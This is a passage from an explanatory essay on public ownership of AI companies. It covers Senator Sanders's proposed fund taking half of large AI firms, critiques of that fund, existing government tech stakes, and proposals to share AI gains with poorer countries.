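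Senator Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further. It would give a public fund a half stake in every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. The companies would issue new shares to the fund, so one with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving existing shareholders' stakes. The fund would get half of every class of share, so a company couldn't give it only non-voting shares. A seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to promote public safety and workers' welfare, even at shareholders' expense.

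The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year. If the companies were worth $10 trillion, the fund's stake would be worth $5 trillion and it could pay out $250 billion, or roughly $730 per American. But the bill doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise that money, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Congress would also have to approve the payments, so they could vary as much as Alaska's.

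The bill was still a proposal on 28 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it passed.

The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* objects to public ownership, warning that a government with shares in the dominant companies would protect them from competitors. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be offering shares as insurance against regulation. If a safety rule cut the value of a $5 trillion public fund by 10%, the public would lose $500 billion on paper, which would give the government a reason to avoid the rule. A smaller stake would weaken that incentive but also pay people less.

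Governments already invest in technology companies, mostly for reasons other than sharing the gains. The United States' 10% stake in Intel is the largest of about 30 such deals described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026, about £7 per resident, to support its AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI.

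### People outside the leading countries

Sanders's fund would benefit people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Most other national schemes would probably also favor their own country's people, because voters decide how their government spends money and foreigners can't vote. Countries without AI companies could tax what their residents spend on AI, but they would have few AI profits to tax.

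Natural resources wouldn't make up for this. Trammell and Patel note that even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income might stay below about 5% for a long time. Foreigners already own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's.

Bostrom argues that after enormous growth, even a fraction of 1% of rich countries' output could pay for a large global handout. If countries that produce $60 trillion a year gave away 0.3% of it, the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would get $33 each. If the donors' output rose a hundredfold, the same percentage would give them about $3,300 each, not far below the $4,200 they now produce per person.

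However, the money would arrive late. If output grew 18% a year, it would take 28 years to rise a hundredfold, and after 14 years the payment would be only about $330. People in poor countries would need help well before then if AI lowered the price of their countries' exports or drew investment away. Voters would also have to keep giving the same percentage as the amount grew from $180 billion to $18 trillion a year.

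Donors could give people shares now instead. With three years of aid at the rate in this example, or $540 billion, they could buy each of those 5.4 billion people $100 of a global index fund. If the fund grew as much as the donors' economies, each stake would eventually be worth $10,000. The fund might grow much less, since today's share prices already include some of the expected gains. The recipients would also depend on foreign governments to respect their property, and would have no vote if those governments decided to take it.
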